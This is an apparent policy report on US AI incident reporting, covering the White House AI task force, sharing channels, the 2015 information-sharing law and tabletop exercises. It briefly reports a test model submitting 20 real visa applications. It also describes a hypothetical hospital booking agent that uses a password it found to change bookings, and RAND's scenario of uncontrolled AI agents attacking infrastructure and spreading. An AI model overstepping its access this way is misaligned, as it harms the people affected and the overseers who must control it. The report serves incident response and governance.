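The newest body in the field is the White House's AI task force, which Trump named the Super Intelligence Force. He announced it on 4 October 2026 and chose the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its job is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure operators, AI firms and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

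The task force had a case within days. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this disclosure prompted the task force's first action. The task force declared that AI companies must disclose incidents involving their models and remedy the harm. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), it presented this as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. However, its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

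The first official meeting followed on 15 October. Members adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle advanced AI. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, they also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability".

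Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, was assigned to build the notification system. The system is meant to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) and other problems, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. By the White House's account, the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The reporting duty that the task force had announced a week earlier therefore rested on a statement and on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with Washington. That wish may be strong, since the government had taken two of Anthropic's products offline in June. But a company that is unsure whether it has to report an incident can't look up the answer.

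Michael's system will need a rule for which events to count. A developer may run an enormous number of agent tasks in a day, and in some of them an agent will open a file it did not need. Counting every such event would bury the serious reports, as the Frontier Model Forum fears, but counting only events with outside victims would leave out most near misses. The industry may get a say in the rule. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may allow leading companies to set up their own body for safety and security standards.

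The task force met again on 12 November. Michael spoke about progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Members discussed how to get infrastructure operators to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. They adopted no rule, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relied on a Reuters report. One of the task force's three subcommittees deals with incident reporting and response. No further news of the notification system had appeared by early December.

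CISA has been absent from public discussion of the White House's AI task force, though it may be involved privately. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result. The concern seems reasonable, because CISA already runs the national programme for exchanging threat data and the JCDC partnership, and its parent department was supposed to lead the AI-ISAC. If a developer tells Michael's office about an attack that also threatens water utilities, somebody has to warn WaterISAC, and CISA has the most practice at passing on such warnings.

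Others would give CISA a larger role. A report in August urged the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency (Johnson 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). The designation would also make the AI-ISAC less unusual, because AI companies would then be a sector like water or finance and could have an ISAC as those sectors do.

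The October guidance on control incidents from NIST, the NSA and CISA adds another reporting channel. Organisations that train or evaluate agents can voluntarily tell the three agencies about control incidents and near misses. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, sees the task force as covering many types of incident and the agencies as concentrating on cases where the model itself oversteps its limits. The visa applications look like one of those cases, since nobody had hacked the model or told it to use the real website.

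### One centre or several?

| Channel | Who shares with whom | What it carries | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC | Undecided; government, developers and infrastructure operators are all candidates | AI security threats | No sign of a launch |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six large developers, with one another | Threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities | Signed by March 2025 |
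| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Organisations report to MITRE, which informs approved members | Anonymised incidents, mainly attacks | Launched October 2024 |
| July coordination group | AI developers and essential services | Software vulnerabilities found by AI | Set up July 2026 |
| SAFE | Organisations that build or use AI | Incidents, near misses and lessons from them | Proposed August 2026; no sign of a launch |
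| AI threat fusion centre | Government and leading developers | Threats of serious misuse, some classified | Proposed July 2026 |
| Task force's notification system | Developers to government | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems | In design |
| NIST, NSA and CISA channel | Organisations that train or evaluate agents, to the three agencies | Control incidents and near misses | Voluntary; guidance published October 2026 |

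A company handling an incident at night would be better off with one contact than with eight. Small organisations in particular can't follow that many channels, and many towns could not even keep up their MS-ISAC membership. A single centre would also make it easier to connect related reports. If a hospital tells MITRE about an odd file and a bank tells the July group about a flaw in the program that loads such files, nobody may notice that the two are related. The number of forums is still growing. DHS has created another, ANCHOR-CI, for infrastructure operators in general, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

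The best-argued case against a new centre comes from IT-ISAC, the technology companies' existing centre. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, its response to the AI Action Plan, argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use. Nobody has set up an ISAC for phishing, and an ISAC is supposed to look at all the threats its members face and rank them. IT-ISAC already had dedicated forums for AI threats, and ISACs pass warnings to each other through their National Council. In IT-ISAC's view, the government could immediately share any intelligence it had about AI threats through these channels, which people already trusted.

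IT-ISAC might lose members and attention to a new centre, so it isn't neutral. Its argument is still persuasive for attacks that use AI. A hospital that receives a convincing fake invoice needs much the same advice whether a person or a model wrote it, and Health-ISAC can give that advice in terms a hospital understands. The argument is weaker for attacks on AI systems. Responding to the altered scan model, for example, takes people who know how to examine a model. IT-ISAC's post is about what attackers do, so it doesn't cover control incidents.

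Trust also limits how much information a single centre could collect. Developers will share things with five competitors under a signed agreement that they would not share with 120 companies, and an intelligence agency will tell neither group what it could tell a few people with security clearances. If all the channels were merged, people would probably go back to sharing the most sensitive information in private phone calls. Several specialised channels that agree on how to pass reports to each other seem more realistic. The seven channels in the table other than the AI-ISAC would need 21 arrangements to share reports directly with one another, but only seven if they all used a common exchange point. The National Council of ISACs does something like this for the industry centres. No one has this role for AI, and the AI-ISAC might be more useful as that exchange point than as an eighth place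 to send reports.

An exchange point can pass on only what the channels collect, and several of them would miss control incidents. The July group carries software vulnerabilities. The fusion centre would concentrate on misuse by people, MITRE's initiative focuses mostly on attacks, and the White House described the AI-ISAC in terms of threats. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement might cover an agent that does something alarming, but only among its six members. The agencies' October channel is meant for control incidents, and the task force's system will presumably accept them, given its first case. Both send information to the government, but neither yet has a published procedure for passing it on to other companies that run the same agent. SAFE would pass it on to them if it opens. Until then, the hospital whose booking agent misbehaved could tell Health-ISAC, which may not know how to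 handle the report, or telephone the other hospitals itself.

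## What discourages companies from sharing, and what does the law protect?

The hospital's security officer will probably have to show her draft report to a lawyer before she tells anyone outside about the altered scan model. The draft records that a technician saw a misplaced scan a week earlier and did not think it important, and that nobody compared the model file with the vendor's original when the hospital installed it. Other hospitals could learn more from those two facts than from the rest of the draft, but the lawyer will want to delete both.

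### What the lawyer is afraid of

The first deterrent is the risk of lawsuits. A patient whose collapsed lung was left at the bottom of the queue may sue, and she will have to show that the hospital was careless. In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery, so her lawyers could obtain the draft and read the hospital's account of its mistakes to a jury. As Hoefer points out, the details that help prevent the next incident, such as what failed and what engineers knew at the time, can also help a regulator or prosecutor build a case.

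In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) says legal risk is the main reason companies have not contributed to the AI Incident Database, which he founded. He began work on this public collection of AI harms in 2018, but companies and governments have not added their own cases in the way he hoped. He explains that an incident record documents harm, which a plaintiff must prove to win damages. Companies have had more reason to worry since March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction while roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits awaited the outcome.

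Many companies do keep records under other names, such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws. These serve some of the purposes of an incident report without using the word "harm". McGregor advises companies to go further and have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. That could make one company's product safer, but the forty other hospitals would still not learn of the incidents. His explanation is based on long experience rather than a survey, and some companies may stay silent simply because reporting takes work and benefits others.

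Even a small legal risk can make reporting much more expensive. In the invented sharing centre with 21 members, a 1 per cent chance of a lawsuit costing 10,000 would triple the expected cost of each report, from 50 to 150.

Trade secrets matter more to the vendor than to the hospital. The vendor's competitors may belong to the same sharing centre, and a full account of how somebody tampered with the scan model might show them how the vendor trains its models and what its tests miss. Both the vendor and the hospital worry about their reputations, because a company that searches hard for incidents and reports ten can look worse than one that never searches.

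Competition law also makes it harder for rivals to share information. It forbids competitors to fix prices or divide up customers, so lawyers get nervous when competitors meet to discuss their products. If six AI developers hear about a dangerous flaw and all withdraw the same feature in the same week, a customer might suspect they had agreed not to compete.

Companies will write shorter reports if they follow the advice of Mary Alexander Myers, who leads the cybersecurity practice at the law firm Jones Day. She told Global Finance that companies should assume regulators, litigants and insurers could obtain whatever they share.

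### What the 2015 law covers

Congress passed the 2015 information-sharing law to remove some of companies' fears about sharing. Before then, a company that reported a weakness in its systems risked exposing secrets to competitors, attracting antitrust scrutiny or facing a shareholder lawsuit, according to CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026). As an example of the harm, the paper cites the ILOVEYOU virus of May 2000, which a sharing organisation for financial firms learned of hours before the government did but did not directly report to the agencies concerned. The paper gives no evidence that legal fears were the reason.

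The law protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and of "defensive measures", which are ways to detect or block a threat. The U.S. Code now defines both in a separate section on cybersecurity terms. An indicator is information necessary to describe or identify things such as malicious probing of a system, a method of defeating a security control, a security vulnerability, a trick that leads a legitimate user to let an attacker in, or the harm an incident caused. Other features of a "cybersecurity threat" also qualify, unless another law forbids their disclosure.

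Such a threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an "unauthorized effort" to damage the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or the information in it. Anyone who shares an indicator gets four main protections:

- Courts must dismiss a lawsuit against a private organisation for sharing or receiving an indicator as the law allows. If the recipient is the federal government, the organisation generally has to use the channel run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).
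- Competitors do not break antitrust law when they exchange indicators, or help each other against a threat, for cybersecurity purposes. They still may not fix prices or divide up a market.
- Members of the public cannot obtain the shared information from the government through a freedom-of-information request.
- Agencies may not use the shared information to regulate or punish the lawful activities of the organisation that sent it. They may draw on it when they write rules about the security of information systems, and they may use it to pursue certain crimes.

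The first protection stops lawsuits over the act of sharing, as CNAS notes, but not lawsuits over the incident. A shareholder has no case against the hospital for telling Health-ISAC about the altered model, but the patient with the collapsed lung still has a case over her injury. The law gives the hospital no general right to keep its internal records, such as a frank engineering note, from her lawyers. A document that was already privileged, such as a lawyer's advice, does not lose that status because the hospital shares it with the government.

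The DHS requirement matters because some of the new AI reporting channels run outside DHS. A defence undersecretary is responsible for the task force's notification system, and the October guidance on control incidents invites reports to NIST and the NSA as well as to CISA. A developer that contacts a defence official directly may not have the same protection from lawsuits as one that goes through DHS. *CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, from the law firm Wiley, lists whether to extend the protection to other departments as a question for Congress. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, also from Wiley, advises companies to consider how liability and confidentiality will work before they join Gold Eagle, a government clearinghouse for software flaws that resulted from the June executive order.

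Sharing is voluntary under the law. As the U.S. Code states, the law gives federal agencies no power to demand information from a company or to make a grant or contract conditional on sharing it. The law therefore does not support the task force's declaration that AI companies must disclose incidents.

### Two reports from one hospital

The altered scan model fits the law well. Somebody changed the file without permission and so damaged the integrity of information on the hospital's server. The file's fingerprint, the mark that triggers the wrong label and the server the file came from all help to identify the threat. The admission that nobody checked the file at installation probably counts too, because the law's definition of a vulnerability includes weaknesses in procedures. Before sharing, the hospital must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat,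 such as the names on the sample scans.

It is still unclear whether the law would protect the hospital if its contract with the vendor forbids it to discuss the product's faults with anyone. The law requires courts to dismiss suits over protected sharing, but it also leaves contracts between private parties in force. The hospital could cite the first provision to defend its warning and the vendor could cite the second to attack it, and the hospital would have no way to settle the question at midnight, when it has to decide whether to send the warning.

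The case of the booking agent that used a password it found is harder, because no outsider was involved. The hospital can safely share some of what happened, since a password in an open folder is a vulnerability whether a thief or an agent finds it.

The rest depends on the words "unauthorized effort". The hospital's lawyer could argue that the definition is about the action and does not require a human attacker, and that the agent had no permission to change those bookings. An opposing lawyer could reply that a program carrying out its task makes no "effort" against anybody, that the new times suited the patients, and that Congress had hackers in mind in 2015. The first reading seems somewhat stronger here, because the agent used a password that was not its own. It would be much weaker if an agent used access the hospital had given it to pay an invoice it was only supposed to prepare. The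 October guidance treats significant unauthorised payments as control incidents, but such a payment need not involve a security weakness.

Even on the generous reading, the law covers only information necessary to describe the threat or the weakness. Other hospitals using the same agent would also want to know what task it was working on, how staff had worded its instructions and why the monitoring missed the incident. A cautious lawyer might let the security officer report the exposed password but nothing about the agent.

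The law may also not cover some AI cases that do have a person behind them. In distillation, somebody sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a competing model on the answers. CNAS wants Congress to protect the sharing of signs of distillation, such as unusual patterns of queries. A customer who distils a model may break only the provider's terms of service, and the law currently excludes actions that only violate consumer terms. It may not cover a phrase that gets dangerous chemistry instructions out of a model either, because the model's safety training can fail while the computer system stays secure. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about problems of that kind, so the law's antitrust exemption may not cover everything they tell each other.

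Specialists differ on how serious the gap is. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he could make a "good argument" that the definitions cover much of what AI requires, though he would still add distillation to them. A CNAS article that Daniel co-wrote puts more weight on the uncertainty. Companies do not know which AI problems the law covers, and DHS's November 2025 guidance does not mention AI. This uncertainty can discourage a company's lawyers from approving disclosure almost as much as a plain exclusion would.

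### A law that keeps expiring

Congress set the law to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. Its protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The second extension ran to the end of September. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

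The main obstacle to a long extension is Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He told Roll Call that he would support one if it came with his amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is about the past conduct of CISA, an agency that shares its initials with the law. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of conflating the two. CNAS reports that Paul has also tried to remove the law's liability protections.

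Peters has sponsored two bills to extend the law through fiscal 2035, one of them without changes. In the House, Andrew Garbarino's bill would renew it for ten years with relatively minor amendments on AI, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025). The House homeland security committee approved the bill unanimously, but it had not reached the floor by October 2026.

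Supporters then turned to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. On 1 November, 35 business groups, including the Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, asked the negotiators to include a ten-year renewal. They argued that AI now lets attackers find and exploit software flaws "at machine speed", so defenders must exchange warnings faster. Of the House and Senate versions, only the House's contains the renewal, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). The Trump administration also wants a simple extension.

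Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that the House introduced another stopgap on 8 December, which would extend the law to 19 March 2027. Neither chamber had yet passed it. The law's long-term prospects look better, because Democrats take control of the Senate in 2027 and Maggie Hassan, a co-sponsor of Peters's plain ten-year extension, is likely to lead the committee.

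The lapses offer a rough test of how much the protections matter. According to CNAS, a legislative staffer had predicted that expiry would cut the flow of threat information by "maybe an 80 to 90 percent". A year after the original expiry, Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change". But his members already had agreements and habits, and a company that expects Congress to restore the law within weeks has little reason to stop sharing. He thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share. If so, the lapses matter more for AI developers and the hospitals that buy from them than for banks that have shared threat data for twenty years.

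### Should a report bring protection from the law?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, addressed the subject on 20 November. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) draws on a meeting of experts over several days, and more than one of them named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. GAO lists better sharing of threat information among 16 policy options, none of which it formally recommends. The report is about attackers and defenders who use AI, so it offers little help with incidents in which an AI agent oversteps its limits. According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO also reports experts' concern that uncertainty about liability makes companies reluctant to share, and mentions long-term legal protection as a possible remedy.

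On 12 November, the White House's AI task force discussed a similar idea, sparing infrastructure operators the fear of legal consequences. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the administration's statement to Reuters, which did not specify the consequences. Congress has options that would affect the patient with the collapsed lung very differently. It could protect the act of sharing, as it did in 2015. It could also bar courts and regulators from using the report as evidence, or excuse the company for the incident itself.

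The argument for protecting reports is that they are meant to prevent further failures, and people withhold information that could be used against them. McGregor credits aviation's safety record to a culture in which people report failures because they expect the system to prevent a repetition rather than punish them. If nobody could use the security officer's draft against the hospital, the lawyer would have no reason to remove its two most useful facts. There is some evidence that legal protection helps. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) found that policies and actions under the 2015 law had "positively contributed" to sharing. But that finding concerns protection for the act of sharing, so it doesn't show how much more companies would reveal if their reports could not be used against them in court.

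Critics can object that protection weakens accountability, because a reckless company could report its worst mistake to put it beyond the regulator's reach. If the law protects only the report, supporters can fairly reply that the regulator could still demand the computer logs, question the staff and punish what it found. But the regulator has to know where to look. An altered scan model is harder for outsiders to notice than a plane crash, and if the report is confidential as well as protected, an investigation may never begin.

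The same difficulty is worse for victims. The patient knows that her diagnosis came late, but she has no way of knowing that a stranger had tampered with the queue. If the hospital would have written its report anyway, perhaps because its engineers needed it to repair the system, a rule that keeps the report out of court would take evidence away from her. Supporters might answer that the hospital would have written nothing without that protection, and in that case she would lose nothing.

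Protecting only the report seems better than excusing the incident. The law could keep the report out of court, leave the logs and other original records open to discovery, and withhold the protection from any organisation that fails to tell the people it harmed. The hospital could then send the security officer's full draft to the sharing centre, but it would also have to write to the patient. Some lawyers would still advise the hospital to say nothing, because the letter could lead to a lawsuit. The rule would at least stop a company from using a report to keep an incident secret.

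Congress would also have to decide which incidents qualify. McGregor recommends that governments begin by collecting AI security incidents, because security agencies already know how to handle such data and companies object less. He sees a possible path in H.R. 9333, a House bill from June 2026. It would define a wider range of terms, from vulnerabilities to accidents and misuse, and start with voluntary reporting. A bill that starts with security would probably get through Congress more easily, but it would protect the report on the scan model first, and the hospital's lawyer would still have the same doubts about the booking agent.

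## What happens in a tabletop exercise on an AI incident, and what can it show?

The hospital's security officer and its lawyer will probably disagree about how much to tell the other hospitals. In a tabletop exercise, they can have that argument months before a real incident, while there is time to settle it.

### From objectives to an improvement plan

The Department of Homeland Security describes the US government's standard method for planning and evaluating exercises in the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). Planners can use it for any kind of emergency, and they begin by deciding what they want to find out. Senior leaders choose the priorities, partly from what went wrong in earlier incidents and exercises, and the planners turn these into objectives that someone can check. If the objective is "Find out whether the night staff can take the scan model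 out of use within 30 minutes and keep a copy of the altered file", rather than "Prepare for AI incidents", the planners know whom to invite and the evaluators know what to watch for.

The planners then write a scenario and divide it into stages. At each stage the facilitator, who leads the discussion, describes the situation at a given moment and puts a list of problems to the players. The hospital might use three stages:

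- **11 p.m.** A radiologist finds a collapsed lung at the bottom of the queue. Whom does she call? Who may switch the model off, and who re-reads the scans it has already sorted?
- **1 a.m.** The IT staff discover that the model file does not match the vendor's original. The vendor's night line tells them to reinstall the model immediately, which would overwrite the altered file. Do they obey? May they warn other hospitals?
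- **9 a.m.** A patient's family asks whether the model delayed her diagnosis, and a journalist has heard a rumour about it. Who answers them, and what does the hospital tell its regulator?

The players have to decide what to do at each stage before they learn what happens next. If they knew from the start that somebody had altered the file, they would skip the hours when everyone assumes the software has a fault, which is when a technician trying to help is most likely to destroy the evidence.

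When a player answers "we would switch it off", a good facilitator asks who would do it, with whose password, and what would happen to the 200 scans already in the queue. The facilitator should also remind players that nobody will blame them for a wrong decision, because people who fear blame tend to recite the official procedure whether or not they would follow it.

Right after the exercise, the players discuss what went well and what didn't in a session called a hot wash. According to FEMA's *Hot Wash*, an experienced facilitator should keep it short and constructive, and players can also fill in feedback forms. The evaluators combine these comments with their own notes, reconstruct what happened and look for root causes. Suppose nobody could authorise the shutdown because the playbook names a manager who works days. The root cause may be that nobody checks the playbook when staff change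 jobs.

The after-action report records such weaknesses along with what worked. An accompanying improvement plan lists corrective actions, ideally each with a named person and a date. The actions should be specific enough to verify, such as "By 1 March, the chief radiologist will appoint a night deputy who can switch off the model" rather than "improve communication". Organisations may still not carry out the plan.

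### CISA's two exercises

Fifteen companies sent people to CISA's first AI tabletop exercise, a four-hour session in June 2024, according to CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*. Microsoft hosted it at its offices in Reston, Virginia. CISA listed OpenAI, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks among the other companies, and the FBI, the NSA and the Department of Defense among the US agencies. Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand watched.

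CISA wanted to explore what the participants could usefully tell each other during an incident involving an AI system, and to see how companies respond when such an incident unfolds in several stages. It also wanted to find weaknesses in government and industry response plans, and to learn what each side needed from the other.

The scenario had three modules. More than 50 people took part for 240 minutes, so each could speak for less than five minutes on average if everyone stayed in one group. That is too little time to test any company's procedures in detail, but enough for people to meet their counterparts and notice that they use the same word for different things. Clayton Romans, the JCDC's associate director, told CyberScoop that part of the purpose was to agree on terms with companies that were new to this work. Even "incident" needed discussion, since it could mean a threat to an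 AI system or a threat that an AI had created to another system.

CISA did not at first disclose what incident it had simulated, which is standard practice for tabletop exercises, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Romans said only that it explored "threats we are seeing now". CISA later published the scenario document, and WaterISAC pointed water utilities to it. Publishing the document was useful because organisations that did not take part can run the same exercise with their own staff.

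The second exercise, in September 2024, used a scenario set in financial services. AI companies and critical infrastructure organisations that were adopting AI tested a draft of CISA's collaboration playbook. Cisco, which took part, wrote that this process made the playbook "practical, actionable, and aligned with real-world challenges". Cisco's staff had helped to create the playbook, so its praise is not independent. The exercise probably improved the draft, but outsiders can't tell how, because neither Cisco nor CISA, in its summary of the exercise, named a passage that changed.

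Most of the results are also unpublished. In September 2025, CISA's page on the two exercises included the scenario for the first but no after-action report for either. The public therefore knows CISA's goals for the exercises but very little about what it learned. A hospital, for example, would like to know whether the companies waited for their lawyers to agree before sharing details, or whether two agencies each thought the other was in charge.

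Companies will be less frank if attackers and competitors can read about their weaknesses afterwards, which is a decent reason for secrecy. But in the same month as its second AI exercise, CISA published *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), the after-action report for a different exercise. It marked the report "clear", the Traffic Light Protocol label for documents that anyone may see. Sharing centres routinely remove names from incident reports, and CISA could probably have done the same with the findings of its AI exercises.

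### Rehearsing the loss of control

RAND, an American research organisation, has published a detailed account of an exercise about AI agents that nobody controls. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the scenario over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run took two hours and needed no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security, and the facilitator played the national security advisor.

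In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible, and the players discuss what to recommend to the president. In the second turn, a week later, they learn that AI agents carried out the attack without anyone directing them. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

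All four groups spent much of the first turn trying to work out who was behind the attack, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China was responsible, players regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If the cause was a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the agent spread. Some players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

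Players in every group also wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but found that they didn't know which machines those were or whether the government could shut them down. With no better guide, they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. One group realised that its plans depended on telephones and networks that the agent would probably have compromised. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Smith and colleagues listed playbooks that the players wanted, including plans for targeted shutdowns, diplomacy and public messages.

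Some of these findings follow from the exercise's design. The planners hid the attacker's identity in the first turn, so the players predictably asked for better ways to identify attackers. The confusion about shutdowns is more informative, because nothing in the scenario forced it. The players had courses of action to discuss, but they knew of no existing plan for shutting down only the riskiest machines.

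The groups also differed in experience. The 50 players across the four runs were 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group had only officials, while another had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. Such different groups ran into the same difficulties, which is mildly reassuring, but a junior analyst playing the secretary of defence can't show much about how a real one would behave.

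The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran a related simulation in Washington on 8 April 2025. Players representing American agencies and foreign governments received ambiguous intelligence that an AI developer might have lost control of a system. The scenario then added signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough in AI. In the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), one attendee, Peter Huang, says "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". He also doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover every such crisis. One attendee's remark is weak evidence, but it is consistent with what RAND's players found.

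European officials have rehearsed a crisis in which people, rather than the AI system, cause the harm. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional model, for large-scale cyberattacks.

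In the planners' scenario, the players' government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so to act against the company, the ministers would have to admit a failure and harm a national asset. They also depended on the company's own account of how dangerous its model was. In the second turn, a rival model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards. Its developer had released the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone could run a copy and pressure on a single company no longer helped.

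The officials had no agreed threshold for when a wave of attacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Shamir and colleagues list agreeing on thresholds in advance as one of the priorities that emerged. A hospital has the same problem on a smaller scale. If its playbook does not set how many misplaced scans justify switching off the model, the night staff will have to debate the number while the queue grows.

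RAND has also published an after-action report on a biological scenario, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). It proposes capabilities including better biological surveillance and early warning.

AI companies hold exercises too, but they say much less about them. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have been privately preparing for the public and political reaction to a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through "a range of potential scenarios", and Anthropic declined to comment. Much of the preparation concerns how to educate members of Congress and influence the laws that might follow, which may be sensible planning for a company but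 will not help an engineer stop an agent.

Planners who want to rehearse a control incident now have a better starting point than RAND had in 2025, because they can use the October 2026 guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes the guidance's ten voluntary practices, which run from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting. An evaluator can compare the players' decisions with those practices.

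### Do exercises improve real responses?

A break-in at a large federal agency in 2024 shows what can happen without an exercise. CISA helped with the response and published an account in September 2025 that did not name the agency. On 11 July, intruders got in through a flaw in the mapping program GeoServer. The flaw had been made public 11 days earlier. They stayed for three weeks before the agency's security staff noticed a suspicious file. On 1 August the agency contained the intrusion and then asked CISA to check whether the intruders still had a way in.

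The agency's response plan had no procedure for bringing in outside help. CISA's investigators could not get remote access to the tool that collected the agency's computer logs, so at first they could not review all the evidence. They also needed approval from the board that oversees changes to the agency's systems before they could install their own detection software. Both rules might be reasonable on an ordinary day, but they slowed down the investigators the agency had called in to help with the intrusion.

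CISA concluded that the agency, which had not tested its plan for a long time, could have found these obstacles by doing so, for example in a tabletop exercise. That seems right, because a facilitator would only have had to ask how CISA's team would log in when it arrived. The same question applies to the hospital, which will need the vendor's engineers to examine the altered model and may never have considered how to give them access.

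However, an exercise would not have prevented the break-in, and it might not have shortened the three weeks in which nobody noticed it. The agency had missed an alert on 15 July and had left one server without detection software. CISA describes the delays in the response without measuring them, so we can't tell from its account how much faster the response would have been after an exercise. CISA also runs and promotes exercises, and it drew this lesson from an agency that had not held one. To judge the value of exercises, we would also need to know about agencies that rehearsed and still had trouble.

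Comparing organisations that hold exercises with those that do not has the same flaw as comparing ISAC members with non-members, since the ones that take part are probably better defended anyway. A two-hour discussion is short enough to test more fairly. A sharing centre could choose 20 of the 40 hospitals at random, run an exercise with them, and a few months later give all 40 the same surprise task, such as taking a test copy of the scan model out of use at night. If the 20 that had practised were no faster, that would suggest the exercise had little practical benefit.

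Without results of that kind, the strongest claim for exercises is that a single one can prove a plan has a gap, because the players run into it. Players follow only one path through the plan, so a successful exercise doesn't prove that the whole plan is sound. For example, the hospital that handles the altered scan model perfectly may still not know how to handle a problem with its booking agent.

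### What a discussion leaves out

Players know that no patient is in danger and no one will sue. A lawyer who approves the warning to the other hospitals in two minutes during an exercise may take two days when the patient is real. Shutting down a system is also easier when nobody has to explain the consequences the next morning. Everyone needed for a decision is usually in the room, whereas in a real incident at night, half of them may not answer the phone. Promising that nobody will be blamed makes players more honest, but it also removes some of the pressure they would face in a real incident.

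Fear of lawsuits, which discourages companies from sharing incident reports, can also discourage them from writing frank after-action reports. If the hospital records in March that nobody can switch off the model at night and has a real incident in June, the report will show that it knew about the problem. A cautious organisation may therefore write a vague report, or none, and lose much of the benefit of the exercise.

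The choice of scenario matters just as much, because planners can only rehearse what they think of. Slides by In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, describe an analysis of 169 AI incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021. Of these, 95 per cent involved no attacker. The causes included unauthorised decisions, user error, and drift, in which the data a model receives gradually changes until its results are no longer reliable. Attacks are probably under-represented, because victims can often keep them quiet, and the incidents predate today's AI agents. Even so, an organisation that rehearses only attacks leaves out a large share of incidents.

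Dramatic scenarios have a similar drawback. RAND's scenario began with 26 deaths, while the disclosure that prompted the White House task force's first action involved 20 visa applications. A cabinet needs to practise for the worst case, but an engineer on a developer's night shift is much more likely to face something small and puzzling that may not be an incident. Near misses would make good material for engineers' exercises if companies were willing to share them.

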